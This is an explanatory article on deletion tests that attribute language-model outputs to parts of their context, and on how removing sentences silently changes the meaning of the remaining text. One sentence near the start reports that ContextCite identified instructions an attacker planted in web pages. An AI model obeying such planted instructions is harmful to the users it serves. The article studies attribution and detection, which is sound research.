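# How deleting text breaks discourse coherence and distorts causal tests of model reliance

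## What is a deletion test meant to show?

A deletion test is meant to show which part of its input a language model relied on. The experimenter removes a few words, a sentence or a paragraph from the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes from the original response. A large change counts as evidence that the model relied on the deleted text, and no change as evidence that it did not. The test requires no access to the model's internals beyond the probabilities it assigns to words, and it suits almost any task, which helps to explain why researchers have used versions of it for at least ten years.

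A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far, and writes by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities. The text so far often includes much more than a question. A search assistant, for instance, retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt. The model may use all, some or none of this added material, which is called the context. If the response is wrong, the cause may be a false sentence in the documents, a true sentence that the model misread, something the model learned in training, or an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, and each needs a different fix. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested their deletion-based method on planted instructions. The method ranked the planted text as the most influential sentence in the prompt in more than 95% of cases, although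 two of the test sets held only about twenty prompts each.

### Reliance and relevance

A person looking for the sentence behind a model's answer will usually pick the one that states the answer. That sentence is relevant, but the model may not have relied on it. Reliance is the causal contribution of a piece of input to the model's output. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused it. For contributive attribution, they had training data in mind. They argue that a tool for drafting legal documents needs corroborative sources to check the draft against local law and contributive sources to show which training documents it borrows from.

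Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to a model's context. Suppose the model misreads a sentence in the context and states something false. A corroborative search finds nothing because the context doesn't support the statement, but a contributive search should return the misread sentence.

A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given without it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in version 1 of a software library. A model that learned this fact in training may give the same answer without the page, and a deletion test will then give the page a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues consider this a defect because they want to credit a passage for the knowledge it carries as well as for its text. Someone who only wants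 to know how this text affected this response can accept the low score as correct. Much of the disagreement about deletion scores seems to be about which of these two things they should measure.

A similar distinction applies to explanations of a model's behaviour, such as a highlighted passage or a written rationale. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they depend on proxies for faithfulness. Deletion is still the usual proxy for highlighted text.

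### Erasing words, erasing rationales

A deletion test compares M(x), the output of model M on input x, with the model's output after part of x is deleted. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the example of a multiple-choice question that includes the line "Hint: B". If the answer changes when the experimenter removes the hint, the hint had an effect. Unlike comparing the wording of the context and the answer, this test is causal, because the experimenter changes the input and observes the result.

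Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, described an early deletion test for language. They used small networks that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They scored each word by erasing it and computing the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words, such as "bonehead" in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal would flip a network's decision about a hotel review.

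Three years later DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned erasure into a standard measurement. ERASER is a benchmark, a shared collection of test material. It comprises seven datasets in which people had marked the rationale for each correct answer, that is, the snippets of text that support it. Agreement with the human marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness they proposed two deletion scores. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it receives the full text x, and r for the rationale under test:

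comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale weakened the prediction, while a low sufficiency score means that the rationale alone nearly preserved it.

In an invented example, a model receives a three-sentence film review: (1) "The plot is thin." (2) "The acting is superb." (3) "It rescues the film." The model is asked whether the reviewer liked the film and answers "yes".

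| Text the model receives | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.90 |
| Without sentence 1 | 0.96 |
| Without sentence 2 | 0.35 |
| Without sentence 3 | 0.88 |
| Sentence 2 alone | 0.84 |

If the proposed rationale is sentence 2, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. On the usual reading, this is a very good rationale.

DeYoung and colleagues used the scores to compare ways of ranking words by importance, deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averaging the results. On real film reviews, a ranking by attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much one word's representation draws on another's) matched the human marks better than a ranking by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of the input. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness,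 at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking. So the words that people found relevant differed from the words whose loss hurt the prediction. LIME itself works by altering the input, however, which may give it an advantage on a score that also does so. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### The leave-one-out score

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, but a chatbot's response can be any text, so the current form of the test follows the probability of the whole response. The leave-one-out score of a sentence is the fall in the log-probability of the response when that one sentence is missing. With R for the response, Q for the question, C for the context and s for the sentence, the formula is:

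leave-one-out score of s = log p(R given Q and C) − log p(R given Q and C without s)

The model assigns a probability to the original response under the shortened context, without writing a new one. In the example, with natural logarithms, sentence 2 scores log 0.90 − log 0.35 = 0.94. Sentence 3 scores 0.02. Sentence 1 scores −0.06, because the "yes" became more probable without it. The probability of a longer response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so falls in log-probability add up. Some researchers therefore divide the total by the number of tokens, as *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, discussed below, does.

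Leave-one-out scoring of a 500-sentence context takes 501 runs of the model, one on the full text and one with each sentence deleted. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation with several shortcuts. It stores intermediate results for the text before the deleted sentence, which saves about half the computation without changing the scores. It deletes whole paragraphs first, then single sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered. It also uses a small model from the same family in place of a large one. Together, these shortcuts can approximate leave-one-out scores more than 300 times faster.

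### ContextCite, step by step

Leave-one-out removes one sentence at a time, while ContextCite removes many at once and then identifies which omissions mattered. ContextCite, developed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, has become a standard sentence-level method.

1. Split the context into d sentences, and keep the question and the original response fixed.
2. Toss a fair coin for each sentence, delete the losers and join up the rest. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened contexts.
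3. For each shortened context, compute the probability p that the model gives to the original response.
4. Convert p to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes it awkward to predict with a straight-line formula; a logit can take any value. The 0.90 and 0.35 of the example become 2.20 and −0.62.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from a list of ones and zeros recording which sentences were present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero.
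6. Read each sentence's weight as its score.

The result is a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates how the language model reacts to deletions. In one example, the context has 98 sentences and 32 random deletions are enough to fit the surrogate. Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as sentences. This reduction depends on sparsity. In the summarisation and question-answering data tested, only a few sentences changed the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more when left out. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k times the logarithm of d. With 32 deletions, attribution takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, though the runs can go in parallel.

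The formula also assumes that the effects of deletions add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say this is likely to fail when several sentences carry the same information, because removing any one of them may have no effect while removing all of them has a large one. They advise holding back a few of the random deletions and checking the formula's predictions against them.

The ContextCite paper judged the scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the response's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted together. The linear datamodeling score uses fresh random deletions. It is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion and the probabilities the model actually gives the response. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients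 and semantic similarity.

This is good evidence that the scores predict the effects of further deletions, but much weaker evidence about reliance, because both yardsticks delete text in the same way as the method does. Trinh and colleagues make this objection after testing ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The way the yardsticks are defined more or less guarantees that the first favours leave-one-out methods and the second favours ContextCite. On one question-answering dataset, ContextCite reached a correlation of 0.97 by the second yardstick. But when Trinh and colleagues trained a model on some of the facts in its context, all four methods' rankings of the passages shifted considerably.

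Such scores remain in wide use. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses the largest leave-one-out drop for each sentence of an answer as one sign of whether the context supports it. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same subtraction to the record of an AI agent's earlier steps to find the step that led to a given action. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) shows that, under a stability assumption, the number of runs needed to estimate all the leave-one-out scores depends on the desired accuracy, not on the prompt's length.

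### One deletion, several changes

All this work reduces the computation needed for the score or makes the score more exact. Whether it is the right score depends on the estimand, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An estimator is the procedure that approximates the estimand. The paper warns that a method can work well by its own standards while its evidence is about a different question from the one in the claim.

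A leave-one-out score could be taken to measure either of two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is how much the response's probability changes when a sentence is deleted and every other word stays the same. The second is how much it would change if the model lacked the information in that sentence and nothing else were different. The score gives the first exactly, but claims about reliance usually concern the second.

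Part of the gap comes from the information the model has besides the deleted sentence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deletion scores can identify the source of a claim in a response. Leave-one-out scores between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, tested on one of the six, did no better than guessing. The proposed reason is that the model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so the deletion score stays small whichever source it used.

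The rest of the gap comes from what deletion does to the remaining text. Without sentence 2 of the film review, the model receives "The plot is thin. It rescues the film." The praise for the acting is gone, as intended, but "it" now refers to the plot, so sentence 3 makes a new claim that fits oddly with sentence 1. The review is also less natural and a third shorter, and its last sentence has moved up one place. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 is the joint effect of all these changes, and we can't tell from the difference alone how much of it is due to the missing praise.

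A text damaged in this way may be off-distribution, meaning that inputs like it were rare or absent in the model's training data. Sun lists such shifts among the limits of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An output can change because the text is strange, regardless of which fact was deleted. ContextCite removes more than a single deletion does, because its coin tosses drop about half the sentences from each shortened context, or about 49 of the 98 in the example above. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a deletion can change whom a later "he" refers to. Li and colleagues had worried about damage earlier, when they searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip a decision. They removed whole words rather than single components of the numerical vectors that represent them, partly because changing components might harm the integrity of the text. Removing words can harm it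 too, but the usual reading of the score attributes the entire change to lost information.

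## What happens to the remaining sentences when one is removed?

Removing a sentence can change what the sentences around it mean, as happened to "It rescues the film" in the film review. Such dependencies are common in ordinary prose. The RST site's *Introduction to RST*, a primer on Rhetorical Structure Theory, a linguistic theory, describes a coherent text as one without non-sequiturs or gaps, where every part has an evident reason to be there and nothing seems to be missing. Deletion can cause both faults, but it can also leave a text that is still coherent and has a different meaning.

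### Pronouns that lose or change their referent

A pronoun gets its meaning from its antecedent, the phrase it refers back to. In a discussion of ContextCite's limitations, Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a three-sentence example:

Before: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco."

After: "John lives in Boston. He sometimes visits San Francisco."

Deleting the sentence about where Charlie lives changes the meaning of "he" in the remaining text from Charlie to John. The experimenter intended to remove only that one fact, but the shortened text also loses the fact that Charlie visits San Francisco and gains a claim that John does, which was not in the original. A reader who sees only the shortened version will find nothing wrong with it.

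If the experimenter also deletes the sentence about John, only "He sometimes visits San Francisco" remains. "He" is now a dangling pronoun with no possible antecedent left in the text, so any reader can see that something is missing.

Deleting a sentence can cause visible damage, where the remaining text reads as broken, or silent reinterpretation, where it reads well but means something else. Which one occurs often depends on small details of wording. If the person in Boston were Joan, the same deletion would remove Charlie and leave "He" with no one to refer to, so the damage would be visible.

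ContextCite drops each sentence with probability one half. Of the shortened versions of this text that keep the sentence with "He", half also keep Charlie's sentence, so "He" still refers to Charlie. A quarter keep John's sentence but not Charlie's, so "He" now refers to John, with no sign of the change. The remaining quarter keep neither, so "He" refers to no one.

The same problem occurs in the texts on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their method. One question asks which artist worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and the model answered Steven Wilson. Two consecutive sentences in the context describe Wilson's career, including his work with King Crimson, but refer to him only as "he". Readers need other sentences that name Wilson to know that these two are about him.

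Words such as "this" and "that" can refer to a whole statement, so removing that statement can make them appear to refer to a different one. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives a real example from extractive summarisation, in which a program shortens an article by copying some of its sentences and dropping the rest. A news story reported that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top, that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and that "that's why" a team from the Indian army planned to climb up and collect it. The program dropped the sentence about rubbish but kept the other two. Although every sentence in the summary is copied word for word from the article, the team now appears to be collecting rubbish because most climbers don't reach the summit.

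### Connectives and unstated links

Connectives such as "therefore" and "however" mark how one statement bears on another. These links between stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or evidence, are coherence relations. After a deletion, the connective joins whatever text now stands next to it. An invented example:

Before: "The factory lost its largest customer in May. A fire destroyed its warehouse in June. The owners therefore closed it."

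After: "The factory lost its largest customer in May. The owners therefore closed it."

The shortened text gives a sensible but different reason for the closure. If the factory had *won* a large order in May, the same deletion would produce "The factory won a large order in May. The owners therefore closed it", and most readers would look for the missing step. Deleting a sentence before "however" can have an effect between these two. If the second sentence is deleted from "The hotel is cheap. The rooms are noisy. However, we would stay again", the low price becomes the drawback. Some readers will find that odd, while others will conclude that the writer distrusts cheap hotels.

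It can be hard to tell what a connective joins, even in an intact text. Marcu notes in *The Rhetorical Parsing of Unrestricted Texts* that connectives do not show how much text they link, and that "but" alone can signal several different relations. In Marcu's example, John likes sweets, most of all ice cream and chocolate; "In contrast, Mary likes fruit. Especially bananas and strawberries." The contrast could be between the two people's general tastes or between particular sentences. If the sentence that mentions Mary is deleted, "Especially bananas and strawberries" comes right after John's ice cream and chocolate, and reads as a list of John's favourites or perhaps of ice cream flavours.

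Many relations between sentences have no connective. In *Assertions from Discourse Structure*, Mann and Thompson, who helped develop Rhetorical Structure Theory, give this example: "They're having a party again next door. I couldn't find a parking space." Readers take the lack of parking as evidence for the party, though no word marks the link. Mann and Thompson call such an unstated link a relational proposition, and they argue that the text asserts it as much as it asserts the sentences themselves, because adding a denial of the link makes the text incoherent. For example, "I'm hungry. Let's go to the Fuji Gardens" is coherent, but it becomes incoherent if the speaker adds that going there won't do anything about the hunger.

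Removing either sentence of such a pair also removes the relation between them. "They're having a party again next door" makes sense without its evidence, and "I couldn't find a parking space" makes sense as a complaint, so a reader wouldn't notice a gap in either case. The meaning of the remaining sentence can also change. "Let's go to the Fuji Gardens" most naturally refers to a restaurant when it appears next to "I'm hungry", but on its own it could equally be an invitation to a park.

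Deletion can also create an unstated link. Marcu cites research in which readers tended to take a sentence without a connective as continuing the topic of the sentence before it. Consider another invented text:

Before: "Dr Osei runs the eye clinic. Dr Lund runs the heart clinic. Patients wait six weeks for an appointment."

After: "Dr Osei runs the eye clinic. Patients wait six weeks for an appointment."

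The six-week wait originally applied to the heart clinic, or perhaps to both clinics, but after the deletion it applies to the eye clinic. The text has no pronoun or connective, so a search for either would not find the problem. Discourse relations without a cue phrase are common. In one set of instructional texts that Marcu cites, 225 of 406 relations (55%) had none.

### Can some sentences go with less harm than others?

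Rhetorical Structure Theory offers a way to predict which deletions will leave a text coherent. Most of its relations join a nucleus, which is more central to the writer's purpose, to a satellite, which supports it. In the parking example, the party is the nucleus and the missing parking space is the satellite.

Mann and Thompson treat satellites as optional. In their example, the writer of a short message asks for a phone call, promises a surprise and gives an extension number. The request, "Call me", is the nucleus, and the other two sentences are satellites. The surprise gives the reader a motive to call, and the number makes the call possible. Mann and Thompson suggest that the nucleus alone would usually be enough for a reader who is already willing and well informed, though they add that this is not always true. Without "Call me", the satellites have no evident point.

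Marcu also claims that a reader can understand a nucleus without its satellite, but not a satellite without its nucleus. In his example, from a magazine article about Mars, "Mars experiences frigid weather conditions" makes sense alone, while the phrase before it, about the planet's distant orbit and thin atmosphere, does not. The example is a somewhat weak test of the claim, because the phrase is not a full sentence and would look grammatically incomplete whatever its role in the argument.

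Linguists also call this procedure a deletion test, but they use it to test the text, with a human reader as judge. According to Stede's *RST Revisited*, removing the units that serve as nuclei should leave an incoherent sequence, while removing the satellites should leave a text that may lack some cohesion but still conveys roughly what the original is about. In Stede's example, a speaker announces that tomorrow's weather will be nice, supports this with "I listened to the latest forecast on the radio", and concludes that a picnic is possible. The announcement is the nucleus, but without it a reader can probably still guess from the picnic that the forecast was good, so even here the prediction is only partly right.

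Some experimental evidence supports a link between nuclei and importance. Marcu, in *From discourse structures to text summaries*, asked 13 graduate students to rate each of 160 units, mostly clauses, from five magazine articles by their importance for a summary. Two trained analysts separately drew up the rhetorical structure of the same articles. The top-ranked units in the analysts' structures included 56% of the units that most students had rated very important, and 66% of the top-ranked units were ones the students had chosen. Random selection gave about 26% on both measures. The link is clearly real, but the structures missed nearly half of the units that most students had rated very important. The students rated units in intact texts, so the experiment bears only indirectly on whether the remaining text would still make sense after a deletion.

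Stede doubts that "nucleus" names a single property. Students who annotated German newspaper commentaries under Stede's supervision gave many reasons for calling one part of a text more central than another: it served the writer's overall aim, its material came up again later, it stood in a main clause, or the theory's definition of the relation required it. These reasons are largely independent and can conflict. What counts as central may also depend on later text. If a text reports that one party supported a strike and another opposed it, neither statement is more central until the writer draws a conclusion about one of the parties.

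Some relations do not divide clearly into nucleus and satellite. In "Jim bought a red sports car to impress his new girl-friend", the theory treats the purchase as the nucleus and the purpose as the satellite, but Stede sees no reason why the purpose could not be the main point. Conditions are a worse problem. Deleting the if-clause can change the meaning of what remains, even though the clause is by definition the satellite and so should be the safer part to delete. Without its condition, "If I win the lottery, I'll buy a sports car" is silently reinterpreted as a definite plan. According to Stede, Mann and Thompson themselves accepted that deletion would not give satisfactory results for conditions and purposes.

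Annotators often treat two parts of a text as equally important when they are allowed to. In the RST Treebank, an annotated collection of texts, 17 relations came in two versions, one with a single nucleus (the more important part) and one with two equal nuclei. Annotators picked the equal version 1,905 times and the single-nucleus version 1,801 times.

Stede finds nuclearity most useful for argumentative text, where claims and their supports form a hierarchy. It explains much less in narrative, which depends on the order of events, and in expository text, which describes what a thing is and how its parts fit together. Researchers often run deletion tests on those two kinds of text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, used Wikipedia articles and news stories. In these texts, the division into nuclei and satellites is a rule of thumb at best, so an experimenter can't assume that deleting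 a satellite leaves the rest intact.

### What a sentence takes for granted

A presupposition is information that a sentence's wording marks as already settled. "She left again", for example, presupposes that she left before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that trigger presuppositions. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has a prime minister. Unlike ordinary content, presuppositions typically survive when the writer turns the statement into a question or a denial. "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" still presupposes that China used to stockpile them.

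Suppose that an experimenter deletes the sentence that established the presupposition. To extend the encyclopedia's example:

Before: "China hoarded copper for ten years. China has stopped stockpiling metals. Prices are falling."

After: "China has stopped stockpiling metals. Prices are falling."

The shortened text reads well because a reader who knew nothing about the hoarding infers it from "stopped". This is accommodation, which von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, describes as an adjustment of the context that happens "quietly and without fuss". In a standard example, a latecomer apologises with "I had to take my daughter to the doctor", and listeners who didn't know the speaker has a daughter add that fact to what they know.

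Easy accommodation creates a separate problem for a deletion test because it restores part of what was deleted. The experimenter removed the statement about hoarding, but the next sentence still implies most of it. Only the copper and the ten years are lost. A sentence may therefore appear to contribute little when a single word in a neighboring sentence still conveys its main content.

According to von Fintel, accommodation works when listeners trust the speaker on the point or do not care enough to dispute it, but is unlikely to work when they already believe the opposite. Readers often accommodate what "again" presupposes easily. Anyone who reads that the neighbours are having a party again will infer that there were earlier parties, though not when or how many.

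"Too" is much harder to repair. The encyclopedia's example "Wilma is pregnant, too" reads normally after the invented sentence "Betty is expecting a baby", but it is very peculiar without that sentence or something like it. A particular person must already have come up in the conversation, so it isn't enough for the reader to suppose that some other woman somewhere is pregnant, though that is certainly true. Von Fintel offers an explanation, using the sentence "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too". Listeners can decide to believe that a speaker has a daughter, but they can't decide what has already been said, and they all know if nobody has mentioned another diner in New York.

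Without an earlier mention, definite descriptions such as "the author" or "the drug" range from easy to nearly impossible for a reader to accept. A reader who has never heard of Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister can accept that there is one, but "Fred is looking for the person" is baffling unless someone has already introduced a person. One proposal is that a description with little content gives the reader too little to build on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this cannot be the whole explanation, since "the lonely carpenter" has plenty of content and can still be hard to accept without an earlier mention.

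In a longer text, when a deletion removes the antecedent of a definite description, readers will often take the description to refer to something else. The RST site analyses the summary of an article about Charles Darwin's scientific work. The summary begins "He tends to be viewed now as a biologist", continues with two clauses about Darwin's main work in geology, and ends "His work contributed significantly to the field", meaning geology. If the two clauses about geology are deleted, readers will naturally take "the field" to mean biology, though a careful reader might notice the mistake from the article's title, "Darwin as a Geologist". If the title is deleted instead, "the field" still refers to geology, but "He" has no antecedent, so readers can see that something is missing.

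How broken a text seems also depends on what the reader expects of it. Von Fintel notes that even the sentence about John's dinner in New York would be unremarkable as the opening of a novel. The reader of a novel acts like someone who joins a conversation halfway through, and waits for later sentences to fill in the rest. Readers may treat a document that has lost its first sentence the same way, because it looks like an excerpt. If the missing sentence comes from the middle, they don't have that reason to overlook the gap. We can't infer from this how a language model handles an unmet presupposition, so that has to be measured.

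### How often the damage occurs

Summarisation research provides the most useful counts, because an extractive summary is the text left after a large deletion. *Learning-Based Single-Document Summarization with Compression and Anaphoricity Constraints* (Durrett, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein, 2016) describes a summariser for New York Times articles that could delete whole sentences or parts of them. When it was not required to keep or restore antecedents, roughly 60% of its summaries contained a pronoun whose antecedent it had deleted.

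Readers noticed fewer problems than this figure suggests. Durrett and colleagues asked crowd workers to count the unclear pronouns in summaries without seeing the original articles.

| Type of summary | Unclear pronouns per summary |
|---|---|
| The article's opening sentences, unaltered | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences selected by the program | 0.32 |
| The full program with its pronoun rules | 0.36 |
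| The full program without its pronoun rules | 0.44 |
| Separate clauses selected by the program | 0.65 |

The workers reported 0.28 unclear pronouns per summary even where the program had only cut off the end of an article, so every figure includes a baseline that has little to do with missing antecedents. For the program without its pronoun rules, they reported 0.44 per summary, which is fewer than the 0.6 or more orphaned pronouns that the 60% figure implies. Workers could presumably guess what some of the orphaned pronouns referred to. Others probably seemed to refer to something else in the summary, and a worker who never saw the article could not have noticed the mistake.

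Zhang and colleagues ran 16 extractive summarization systems on 100 English news articles from a standard collection and checked the resulting 1,600 summaries against the articles. Four annotators trained in computer science or language processing labelled the summaries over about three months. Two annotators labelled each summary independently, with the article in view, then settled their differences about pronouns and connectives together. The annotators found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%.

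| Problem in the summary | Share of summaries | Usual kind of damage |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or noun phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | Silent |
| A pronoun or noun phrase has an unclear antecedent or none | 15.4% | Visible |
| A connective or fragment joins the wrong text | 1.1% | Silent |
| A connective or fragment lacks the text it needs | 10.7% | Visible |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | Mostly silent |

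The right-hand column is this report's interpretation, and it doesn't fit every case. For example, "unclear" antecedents include cases with two candidates, where a reader may choose the wrong one without noticing. The shares add up to more than 30.3% because a summary can have several problems. Excluding the last row, the annotators recorded visible problems about five times as often as silent ones.

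Silent changes are probably more common than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues did not count broken relations that had no connective, because these hardly appeared in their data and would have been hard to label consistently, so the first four rows exclude cases like the clinic example. Silent changes are also harder for software to find. A program that compared each pronoun's referent in the summary with its referent in the article flagged 32 cases, of which 28 were real errors, but the annotators had marked 60. Its correlation with the annotators' labels was 0.25, compared with 0.48 for the corresponding check for missing antecedents.

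### From summaries to single deletions

A summary drops most of an article, while a leave-one-out test drops one sentence, so the rates do not transfer directly. They can be roughly converted by assuming that a typical summary has three sentences, that each has lost its original neighbours, and that each is equally and independently likely to be damaged. A rate of 30.3% per summary then corresponds to about 11% per cut, which would mean around eleven deletions that damage a neighbour in a leave-one-out test on a 98-sentence document. All three assumptions are crude, so the true number could be well above or below this.

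Deleting a single sentence should be safer in some ways than extracting a summary. An article usually mentions its main characters many times, and one deletion leaves the other mentions in place. Sentences also usually depend on earlier ones, so deleting the last sentence of a document will rarely harm what comes before it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the summaries with the fewest problems came from a system that kept an article's first three sentences. Those with the most came from two systems that picked whichever passages best matched a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article.

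Removing one sentence from a document should do less damage overall than reducing it to a three-sentence summary, but a larger share of that damage is likely to go unnoticed. In the summary, a pronoun that has lost its antecedent may have nothing else to refer to, so readers can tell that something is missing. A document that has lost one sentence still has dozens of others, and one of them will often supply another man, company or cause that readers can mistake for the missing one.

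The size of the deleted piece also matters. In Durrett and colleagues' ratings, selecting clauses gave about twice as many unclear pronouns as selecting whole sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's scores predicted the results of further deletions less well when the method was applied to single words than to sentences. They suggest this is partly because words depend on each other much more strongly than sentences do.

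The summarisation figures are a closer guide for two common procedures. ContextCite drops about half the sentences at a time, so about half of those that remain have lost the sentence immediately before them. The sufficiency score keeps only the supposed rationale, which is effectively extractive summarisation. However, the figures come from English news. In a small check of 23 summaries of biomedical papers, Zhang and colleagues found two references to the wrong thing, five unclear or missing antecedents and two faulty connections.

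## Do language models react to broken coherence?

A dangling pronoun can distort a deletion test only if it changes the model's output. Most experiments on this question measure surprisal, the negative log-probability that a model gives to a word in its context. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4. If coherence matters to a model's predictions, a word should have a higher surprisal after a text that it doesn't fit. The leave-one-out score is also a difference in surprisal.

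### "Again" without an earlier event

In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch stories from experiments on human readers. The models had between about 125 million and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one story, Megan is hungry and finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby. In the middle of the story, readers learn what she ate and did not eat, and in the last sentence, she "again" ate an apple the next morning.

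The last sentence stays the same, but the middle has four versions, because the target (the fruit Megan ate) and the distractor (the fruit she did not eat) can each match or mismatch the later word "apple". The table gives the average surprisal, in bits, of "an apple" or the corresponding phrase across 36 such stories, for two of the ten models.

| Earlier in the story | Target | Distractor | GEITje (7 billion parameters) | GPT-Neo (125 million) |
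|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ate a yellow apple but no green apple | Match | Match | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| She ate a yellow apple but no green pear | Match | Mismatch | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| She ate a yellow pear but no green apple | Mismatch | Match | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| She ate a yellow pear but no green pear | Mismatch | Mismatch | 17.4 | 13.3 |

Surprisal rose in this order in all ten models. Both pear stories are incoherent, because neither establishes that Megan had eaten an apple before. Yet in GEITje, mentioning an apple that she did *not* eat lowers the surprisal by almost 9 bits, which makes the phrase more than 400 times as probable. This is a coherence illusion, in which an incoherent text seems coherent because something in it resembles the missing piece. People are also subject to this illusion. In the original experiments, they read incoherent stories faster when the stories contained a matching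 distractor, and GEITje's surprisal predicted how long they looked at the phrase.

Some of the 9 bits probably comes from word repetition rather than from "again". Takmaz and colleagues note that language models tend to raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not, and the story with two pears never mentions an apple. The two middle rows of the table are a fairer comparison, because both mention one apple and one pear and differ only in which one Megan ate. Between them, GEITje's surprisal rises by 3.9 bits, a 15-fold fall in probability, so its predictions do depend on which fruit she ate. GPT-Neo's surprisal rises by only 0.9 bits. In another set of stories, where a second person ate the distractor, the same comparison gives 3.6 bits for GEITje and 0.1 for GPT-Neo, so the smaller model's prediction hardly depended on whether the right person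 had eaten the apple.

Every story contains "again" or "too", so even GEITje's 3.9 bits may partly reflect an expectation that people who eat apples will keep eating them. The stories with "too" gave a weaker result. In the Dutch-only models, surprisal was about the same whether the target or the distractor matched, although human readers find a missing antecedent for "too" especially hard to repair. However, the published example has only a mild mismatch, between "businesswoman" and "businessman".

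A deletion can produce either situation. If the deleted sentence described the only event that "again" could refer to, the remaining text resembles the story with two pears, and surprisal should rise sharply. If a similar event remains, the rise should be much smaller. The model would then react least when the deletion silently changes which event "again" refers to. Low surprisal after a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the text kept its meaning.

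Measurements inside one of the models, a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, support the same conclusion. Takmaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the four versions apart from the model's internal state. It was right 72% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and when it was wrong, it mostly confused the coherent stories with the illusion. All this evidence comes from stories with substituted words, not stories with a sentence missing.

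### Names replaced by pronouns

In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa and colleagues (2026) damaged references directly. They used four collections of English texts for which other researchers had recorded how long people spent on each word. GPT-2 models computed the surprisal of every word, and the researchers measured how much these values improved a statistical prediction of the reading times. They then altered the models' context by replacing references to any person or thing mentioned more than once with pronouns. In one passage, where a character called Blue Throat leers at a stranger, the altered text reads "He leered at him."

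In a control version, they used pronouns for the people and things mentioned only once. This changed about as many tokens (21,640, compared with 22,695) but left the recurring names intact. They always kept the original form of the word whose surprisal they measured, so only the context differed.

With the longest contexts, replacing the recurring names reduced the contribution of surprisal by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the collection and how reading was measured. The control reduced it less in three of the four collections. In the fourth, where texts average only 60 tokens, the effects of the two alterations did not differ. Neither alteration made much difference when the models received ten tokens of context or fewer, as one would expect if the reduction came from broken links between sentences.

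Kajikawa and colleagues point out that both altered texts are off-distribution for a model trained on ordinary English. The control looks stranger, with phrases such as "his supporting his", while the version without recurring names reads fluently but leaves it unclear who is who. The more fluent version worsened the predictions more than the control did, which counts against the idea that models react only to text that looks odd.

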